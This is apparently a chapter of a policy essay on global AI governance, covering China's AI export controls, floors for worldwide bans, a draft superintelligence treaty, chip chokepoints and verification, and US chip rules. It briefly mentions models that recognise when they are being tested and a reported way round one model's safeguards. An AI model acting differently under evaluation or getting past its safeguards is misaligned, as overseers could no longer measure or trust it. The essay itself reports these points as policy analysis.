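After blocking the Manus sale, China broadened its control over departing companies. A State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, added security reviews and continuing supervision of investments, according to China Briefing's *China’s New ODI Regulation* (2026). Jennings (2026) reported in *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law* that the regulation also covers offshore technology transfers. Lim and Loo (2026) noted in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* that the rules particularly affect companies that use Singapore as a gateway.

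On 16 October, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban some of these exports outright, including the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

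China's draft would cover a developer that deploys a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it would not cover one that serves foreign users from China through a website, app or programming interface. The EU regulates models sold in Europe wherever their developers trained them, whereas China's draft would restrict where the technology may go and leave most sales unrestricted.

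The exceptions are large. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, and companies could get simplified licences for open-source exports and for their own computing centres abroad. Beijing may want to narrow the open-source route later. According to Trivium China, the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about controls that could change how they release model weights. Consultation on the October draft closed on 15 November. Exporters must already register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules.

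One stated aim of the draft is to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malware on their own. But it is also part of China's rivalry with the United States. A developer that wanted to move to a country with stricter safety rules would need the same licence as one looking for looser rules. Controls on departure also would not stop a dangerous training run that the Chinese government itself wanted.

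Controls on technology are also hard to separate from controls on people. A licence can cover a file, but much of an AI company's value lies in what its engineers know, which they take with them when they leave the country. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026) reported in July that Beijing's new measures also restrict the departure of high-tech staff. These measures may now block engineers who want to leave because they fear the government, as well as those who want to sell Chinese technology.

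## Banning a few activities worldwide and leaving the rest to each jurisdiction

China's new rules may trap engineers as well as technology, and a global regime with broad powers could do the same everywhere at once. States could reduce that danger by agreeing worldwide only on the small set of prohibitions assumed in the earlier arithmetic, with each state deciding everything else for itself. The hard part is choosing those prohibitions and then keeping others from being added.

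### Oates, subsidiarity and Nozick

The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard version of this idea in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Roughly, the smallest government whose territory contains an activity's costs and benefits should decide on it, unless a larger one could provide it much more cheaply. Under this rule, a town would run its own street lights, but a national government would run the air force.

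Suppose five of ten countries would each gain 10 from allowing AI therapists, and the other five would each lose 10. If the effects stay within each country and each country decides for itself, the total gain is 50. The total would be 0 under either a worldwide ban or worldwide permission.

Now suppose the activity is a risky training run, and each country that allows it also does 3 units of harm to each of the other nine. A permissive country gains 10 units but does 27 units of harm elsewhere, so national decisions give a total of −85, and a worldwide ban is better. The break-even point is about 1.1 units of harm to each of the others, so some harm abroad is not enough to justify a worldwide rule.

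The European Union has a similar principle, called subsidiarity. Outside the areas where it alone may legislate, the Union should act only if its members can't achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can do it better.

The philosopher Robert Nozick started from freedom rather than efficiency. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, including communist or strictly religious ones. A central authority settles conflicts between communities and protects each person's right to leave, so that right is one of the rules that apply everywhere. Nozick set aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough to do this, because he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances, but that question is most of the problem for a global AI regime.

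### Floors and harmonisation

Full harmonisation holds every jurisdiction to the same rule, while a floor lets each one adopt stricter rules but not looser ones. If a floor banned training runs above some size, Norway could ban runs half as large, and Brazil could still decide for itself whether chatbots may give legal advice.

States can also meet the same minimum standard in different ways. For example, one might license data centres and another might own them. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) calls this functional equivalence, and its central finding is that effective governance doesn't require identical laws. Where companies need compatible rules, governments can recognise each other's approvals, an option that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes under policy interoperability.

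This freedom is limited because other states have to be able to check that a prohibition is working. A government that enforced the ban through secret orders might comply fully, but other states could not verify this.

### A test for what belongs in the floor

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assessed nine areas of AI policy using four factors that give states a reason to govern something internationally. The factors are externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity (some governments can't regulate an activity well on their own), and interoperability (systems or companies need rules that work together across borders).

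Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international governance in five areas, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of compute providers. They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

Banning an activity everywhere is a much stronger step than governing it internationally, so the factors need some adapting to apply to bans. Uneven capacity is a reason to lend a country inspectors or share test results with it. Interoperability is a reason for common standards, which countries can often adopt voluntarily. Only serious harm abroad can justify a worldwide ban. Arbitrage strengthens the case when the activity would still cause that harm after moving to another jurisdiction.

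| Case | Harm abroad | Can developers or users avoid national rules? | Uneven capacity | Need for common standards | In the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beyond a compute limit | Possibly catastrophic | Yes | Large | High, for counting compute | Yes, if the limit tracks danger |
| AI help with biological weapons | Possibly catastrophic | Yes | Large | High, for testing models | Yes |
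| Chatbot speech rules | Usually small | Yes | Moderate | Low | No |
| Privacy | Usually small | Partly | Moderate | High, for trade | No |

These ratings are judgement calls. The case for the compute limit depends on whether runs of that size could cause a disaster, and a limit set too low would ban harmless work everywhere.

Biological weapons are an easier case, because nearly all states have already renounced them under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The AI ban would still be difficult to word. Banning AI that discusses viruses would be far too broad, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as attackers. A ban on releasing models that substantially help untrained people make a weapon would target the danger more closely.

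Arbitrage alone isn't enough to justify a worldwide ban. If a government forbids chatbots to criticise its president, people may get around the rule by using a foreign one. But that does no serious harm to anyone, and the journalist in the opening case may depend on a foreign chatbot.

Governments will disagree about what counts as harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and weakened social cohesion, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He may well be right, but a worldwide ban on AI falsehoods would need someone to decide what is false, and a president could use that power against journalists.

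Countries can get compatible privacy rules without a worldwide ban. Several countries outside the EU have brought their laws into line with the EU's data protection regulation, which the European Parliament has welcomed (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the study's partners, recommends national or less international governance for all four areas with lower or mixed benefits. One of those areas is chip distribution, which the most detailed proposal for a floor would control very tightly.

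### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and consists of fifteen articles with commentary. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a prohibition, and Scher and colleagues presented a 2026 version of their paper as a description of how the prohibition could work.

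**Parties.** The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. Each Council member would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would run the regime from day to day. Other states could join and recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed to it, even if all of those states objected.

**Compute.** The draft sets these limits (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip):

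| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

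Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24, so a developer who stayed within the chip limit would find it hard to reach the banned level. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using such models. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

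Members would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI outside monitored sites. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

**Verification.** Within 120 days, members would have to move all their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors and instruments would monitor their use. If a member suspected a secret site, it could request an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. The Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues also expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

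Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, though non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member states. If members had credible evidence that a non-member was building superintelligence, they could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. States that never agreed to the ban on building superintelligence would therefore have to obey it too.

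**Change and withdrawal.** In an emergency, the director-general could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Members would review the agreement every three years. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It would then face the same threat of force as any other non-member, so leaving would not free it from the agreement's main rule.

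### How narrow the draft is

Most people would notice little change under the draft agreement, at least at first. They could still use existing chatbots, and companies could develop AI for particular jobs such as discovering drugs. Members would keep their own laws on speech, privacy, copyright and nearly everything else.

Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Several million people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could feasibly monitor 5,000 people, but a ban on publishing would apply to anyone who might have a useful research idea.

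Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include it in their proposal because a limit on compute doesn't stop developers from using compute more efficiently. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a seventh. Another advance of that size could make the limit ineffective with little warning.

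Their main legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside the government. Whether this is constitutional is still unresolved. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. The precedent is also weaker for AI because governments did most nuclear weapons research, while AI research is spread across companies, universities and people's homes.

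The draft would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers who report violations, and to their families. But if a researcher fled because her government had wrongly classified her work as dangerous, every member would have to enforce the same classification. She could appeal to the technical body, which answers to the Council.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Their argument fits Forethought's account of how a leading project could end pluralism, but they compare their draft only with having no agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they submitted to oversight. That would probably need fewer restrictions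 on research, but it would rely on auditors to recognise a dangerous model in time.

### The call for AI red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has much broader support but far less detail. It launched in September 2025, and its signatories include more than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people, 15 of whom have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It calls on governments to agree on red lines for AI and have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

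The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, which probably helped it attract signatures. Its examples range from giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons to letting chatbots pass as human. Nuclear launch clearly meets the test for a worldwide ban. Impersonation is mostly a matter for each country's consumer law, although cross-border fraud complicates this.

Mass surveillance, another of the campaign's examples, is harder to classify. Most of the harm stays within the country that does it, so Oates's rule would leave it to national governments. But surveillance can stop people from leaving, which Nozick's framework would forbid. Anyone worried about permanent rule also has a reason to want a worldwide ban, even if the effects never cross a border. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance,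 but it isn't binding, and some of those governments still use AI this way.

As of 5 December, governments have not agreed on any enforceable red lines, and with less than four weeks left they will almost certainly miss the deadline. They discussed the idea more in the autumn. On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

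Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Singapore signed, which is encouraging because Manus moved there, but the statement isn't binding.

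On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His timeline is later than the red lines campaign wanted, and his request is less definite, because states could set up a testing regime without banning anything.

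### How a floor grows

Even an honest regulator may have to keep expanding the worldwide restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if reaching a dangerous capability takes 10^24 operations today, it will take 10^24/3^*t* after *t* years. To keep developers from reaching it unnoticed, inspectors would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters by the same factor.

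| Years from now | Operations needed | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. After five years, inspectors would have to monitor computers no more powerful than many gaming computers. The estimate was made before AI systems did much AI research, so the rate may now be higher.

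A successful research ban would slow this down, which is the best argument for having one. A floor that limits only compute starts small but has to cover more and more machines. If it also bans research, it starts much larger but may not have to grow as fast. Either way, it's hard to promise that the floor will start small and stay small.

Definitions can also widen a ban. The draft defines superintelligence narrowly, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because researchers might otherwise switch to a method the agreement didn't cover.

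Governments could extend the ban on research that undermines verification further beyond its purpose than the other bans. Software that hides what a computer is doing can conceal a training run or protect a dissident's files. Until 1996, American export law classified cryptography as a defence article, alongside weapons. A government that wanted to read everyone's messages could argue that AI risk justifies similar controls.

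Inspectors also tend to need wider access over time. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked material that states had declared until Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it adopted a model protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in more places. The expansion was reasonable, and each state could choose whether to accept it. Under the draft AI agreement, the Council could impose a similar expansion on all members.

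AI already in use creates the same pressure. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Amodei reported that AI systems were helping to build their successors. Inspectors might now have to check how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive.

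### Ways to limit the growth

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. The draft also makes emergency changes lapse after thirty days and caps inspections of suspected secret sites at 20 per country per year, though the Council can raise the cap. The main safeguard is the veto, which protects the United States and China from each other but doesn't protect the other members if the two agree.

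The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier than amendments, and an AI agreement could build on this. A technical body could adjust compute limits quickly, but members would have to ratify any new kind of prohibited activity. The agreement would also need to set a minimum computing power for inspections, such as that of the most powerful computer households commonly own, which could be lowered only by ratification. Otherwise, technical changes alone could extend inspections to people's homes.

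A sunset clause, under which the agreement expires unless members renew it, would make permanent powers less likely. But it would also let one important state end the agreement by refusing to renew, perhaps at the most dangerous moment. It may be better to let only the expansions expire, as the thirty-day rule does, and keep the original prohibitions in force.

The EU's experience suggests that letting members object to a central body's expansion would restrain it only modestly. Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to force the European Commission to reconsider a proposal if enough of them object that it breaches subsidiarity. They did this three times in the first fifteen years, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals. This kind of check makes expansion visible but usually doesn't prevent it, because the central body only has to reconsider.

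### A floor that misses the danger

A set of worldwide bans kept small to preserve freedom might fail to prevent the disaster it was meant to prevent. A ban on training above 10^24 operations would not have stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident if it had taken effect the day before, because the agents already existed. It also would not cover a smaller model built specifically to design pathogens. Some developers now improve results by letting a model use more compute when it answers, and a limit on training does not apply to that compute.

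Amodei's proposed speed limits would restrict how fast developers advance, and the 21 countries want thresholds based on what models can do. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A prohibition that applies only after training may come too late, and capabilities are harder to measure in models that recognise when they are being tested.

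A floor could use both measures, with inspectors choosing which projects to examine by their compute and which to stop by their capability. Most large training runs could then go ahead, and inspectors would have less reason to control research in general. But they would need to examine models during training and have the power to halt a run within hours. The floor would prohibit less but give inspectors more discretion, and a government that gained control of them could stop its rivals' projects while letting its own continue.

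## Controlling AI through the supply of advanced chips

Inspectors can halt a training run only if the host state lets them in. Other states may still have some control if the host has to import its chips. The second state in the opening case could welcome the company and its forty engineers, but it couldn't make any of the tens of thousands of specialised chips that a frontier run needs.

### Where a few firms could deny supply

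A *chokepoint* is a stage of a supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny supply to others. The supply chain for AI chips has several:

| Stage | Leading firms | Approximate share | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on silicon | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Factories for the most advanced processors | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together | South Korea, United States |
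| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of computing power | United States |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% of spending together | United States |

These are industry estimates from 2025 and early 2026. ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company sells one.

Buyers have the fewest alternatives at the start of the supply chain. A customer whom Nvidia turns away might try AMD, but TSMC also makes AMD's chips, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. Memory has three suppliers, so denying it to a buyer would require all three to refuse, either by choice or because governments ordered them to.

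The United States can restrict what ASML and TSMC sell, even though neither company has its main factories there. Its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

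### Why governments can control compute but not ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than other ingredients of AI because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make the chips.

Compute is easier to control than ideas are. A large cluster is detectable because it uses as much electricity as a city and releases that energy as heat, and a seller can refuse to supply the chips. An idea for a better training method fits in an email, and nobody can withdraw it from people who have read it.

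An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips, but has no similar way to measure how much a research team knows. If each of 10,000 chips performs at most 10^15 operations per second, then in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) they can perform no more than about 9 × 10^25 operations. The inspector can calculate this limit without seeing any of the developer's code.

All four properties are strongest for the largest training runs. They help much less when a dangerous system needs only a few chips, because those are easy to hide and someone may already own them.

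### Five ways to control chips

Export licences control who gets chips, while the other methods mostly concern what happens afterwards.

| Method | What it measures | Who holds the keys | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Chip performance, buyer, destination | The exporting government | In force since 2022 |
| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who has them | Whoever keeps the list | Company records exist, but no worldwide registry |
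| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chipmaker, and governments that audit it | In early use |
| Cloud reporting | Who rents how much compute | Cloud providers and their regulators | Partly required |
| Device on the chip | What the chip computes | Whoever can approve new rules | Mostly research |

An export licence lets a government refuse a sale, but it has little effect on a chip that has already left the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

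A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and site, so that inspectors can look for missing chips without checking every one. Suppose a data centre has secretly passed on 2% of its chips, and an inspector asks to see 150 chosen at random. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The same sample size works as well for a site with half a million chips as for one with ten thousand. Sampling can't find a chip that never entered the registry, so supporters want registration to begin at the factory.

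In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make a chip in Shenzhen answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds.

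Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software combines signal delays with other data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one large training cluster contains (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no start date and cited an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

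A developer can use chips through the cloud without importing them, so cloud providers have to know their customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that an American rule from January 2026 requires Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen their own customers and keep banned ones from using the chips remotely. A provider can measure how much compute a customer rents, but it may not know whether the customer is training a model or running one, or who controls a shell company that rents from it.

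The simplest proposed on-chip device is an offline licence, which would let a chip perform a set number of operations and then stop until its owner obtained another licence. Another proposal, a "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a certain group of chips, so that nobody could combine small purchases into a large cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing both now, while more ambitious devices are still under development.

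The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe it in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. The basic idea works like this:

1. The manufacturer seals a small "guarantee processor" into a tamper-proof enclosure together with the AI chip.
2. The guarantee processor watches the chip's instructions and data transfers.
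3. It compares them with agreed rules, such as a limit on the operations in one training run.
4. It either certifies that the chip obeyed the rules, without revealing the developer's code or data, or blocks a computation that would break them.
5. Authorised parties can update the rules as AI changes.

A company could use flexHEGs to prove to a foreign rival that it had stopped training, and such proof might end a race. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called flexHEGs conceptual in 2025, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the device, older chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two, but they could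 still do every training run they could do before.

Human inspectors would be quicker to introduce. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside data centre staff could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible, but inspections require the host's consent.

### American chip rules in December 2026

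The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed course several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the US partly relaxed its policy towards China, moving chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The conditions include testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply. On 31 May, the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to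 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

The rule on rented compute that the Commerce Department announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
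- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Most advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.
- The Diffusion Rule is formally gone, along with its export category for model weights.

The rule measures compute by "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold for a data centre, or for several linked ones, is 12 million. An H100 chip has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100s. At the chip speeds assumed in the draft treaty, that many could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks. The threshold is sensible for slowing down a rival's whole industry, but one customer below it could still do a training run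 as large as the draft treaty would ban.

The exemption for American customers leaves a bigger safety gap. If the company in the opening case kept its headquarters in California and moved only its training run to Malaysia, it could qualify for the exemption regardless of how dangerous the run was, although its supplier would have to report the export.

Congress may soon go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported. None of the three is law yet:

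- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give American partners 150 days to adopt matching controls.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

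The dispute over the Chip Security Act is mostly about whether tracking works. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe. As drafted, the bill would also accept inspections or a company's own attestations, so it may lead to little location checking.

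### Control without a world police force

Supporters of chip controls see them as a way to restrain dangerous AI without a central political authority. A government can block chip sales without sending police abroad, arresting anyone or overruling a foreign court. The country denied the chips keeps its own laws and can still shelter dissidents. The journalist in the opening case needs to be able to cross a border, which doesn't require advanced chips.

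Devices on the chip could in theory limit even the seller's power. Manufacturers could build in a few rules that nobody can change later, or rival governments could each hold a key, so that changing the rules requires all of them to agree. If a device can only count operations, no future government can use it to read a journalist's messages.

Fixed rules would soon be out of date because the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling. This is why flexHEG rules are meant to be flexible, but their effect then depends on who can change them.

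Suppose there are five keyholders and any *k* of them can change the rules. Each has a 20% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to abuse the system. When a change is justified, each has a 10% chance of refusing to sign. If the keyholders are independent of one another, the probabilities are:

| Signatures needed | An abuser controls enough keys | A justified change fails |
|---|---|---|
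| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three or four signatures looks like a reasonable compromise if the five keyholders are independent. The United States and four allies that depend on it for defence would not be, so the risk of abuse with those five may be closer to that of a single keyholder.

In 1993 the American government proposed splitting keys in this way for the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while allowing investigators with legal authority to listen. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so neither could have listened alone, though both answered to the same president. The following year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way around the system, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

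Keys are also easier to divide among governments than factories are. Five governments could each hold a key, but nearly all the chips would still come from TSMC. An extra key hidden during design or manufacture would defeat the arrangement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware so that rivals can examine the design. They would still need to take apart a random sample of finished chips to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

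### Power for the states that hold the chokepoint

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how trade can give some states power over others. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main examples come from finance and the internet, but chips fit well too. Location checks and cloud reports let the United States watch, and licences let it cut others off.

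Chip controls avoid a world government by giving much of the power it would have to one or two national governments. Citizens of other countries have no vote in those governments and usually no right of appeal. The controls could also make permanent rule more likely. If AI becomes decisive in war, a state that keeps the best chips for itself is also building the kind of lead that Forethought fears.

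In 2025, China objected to American power over exported chips. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely.

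A Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company's chips contain a backdoor, Fortune (2025) reported. In the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia opposed remote shutdown altogether and pointed out that its processors are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Nvidia has a commercial reason to argue this, since few foreign customers would buy a chip that the US government could turn off. But remote shutdown would also create a new common cause of failure, the kind that independent jurisdictions are supposed to prevent, because anyone who stole the shutdown keys could disable computers in many countries at once.

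The Chinese regulator's worry about future chips was reasonable, though it may have wanted leverage in negotiations or an excuse to favour domestic suppliers. A Chinese buyer can't easily tell a chip that only reports its location from one that can do more, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of tracking or monitoring.

The clearest example of the chokepoint effect in AI so far involved models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order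 limiting foreign access* (2026) also reported the order and the shutdown.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company, describing its own product, said that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the order had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It did not object to the government having the power to issue such orders, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

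About three weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The broadcaster DW reported that he did so after Anthropic made several commitments, including to look for and address security problems. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the original order an escalation in the use of export controls.

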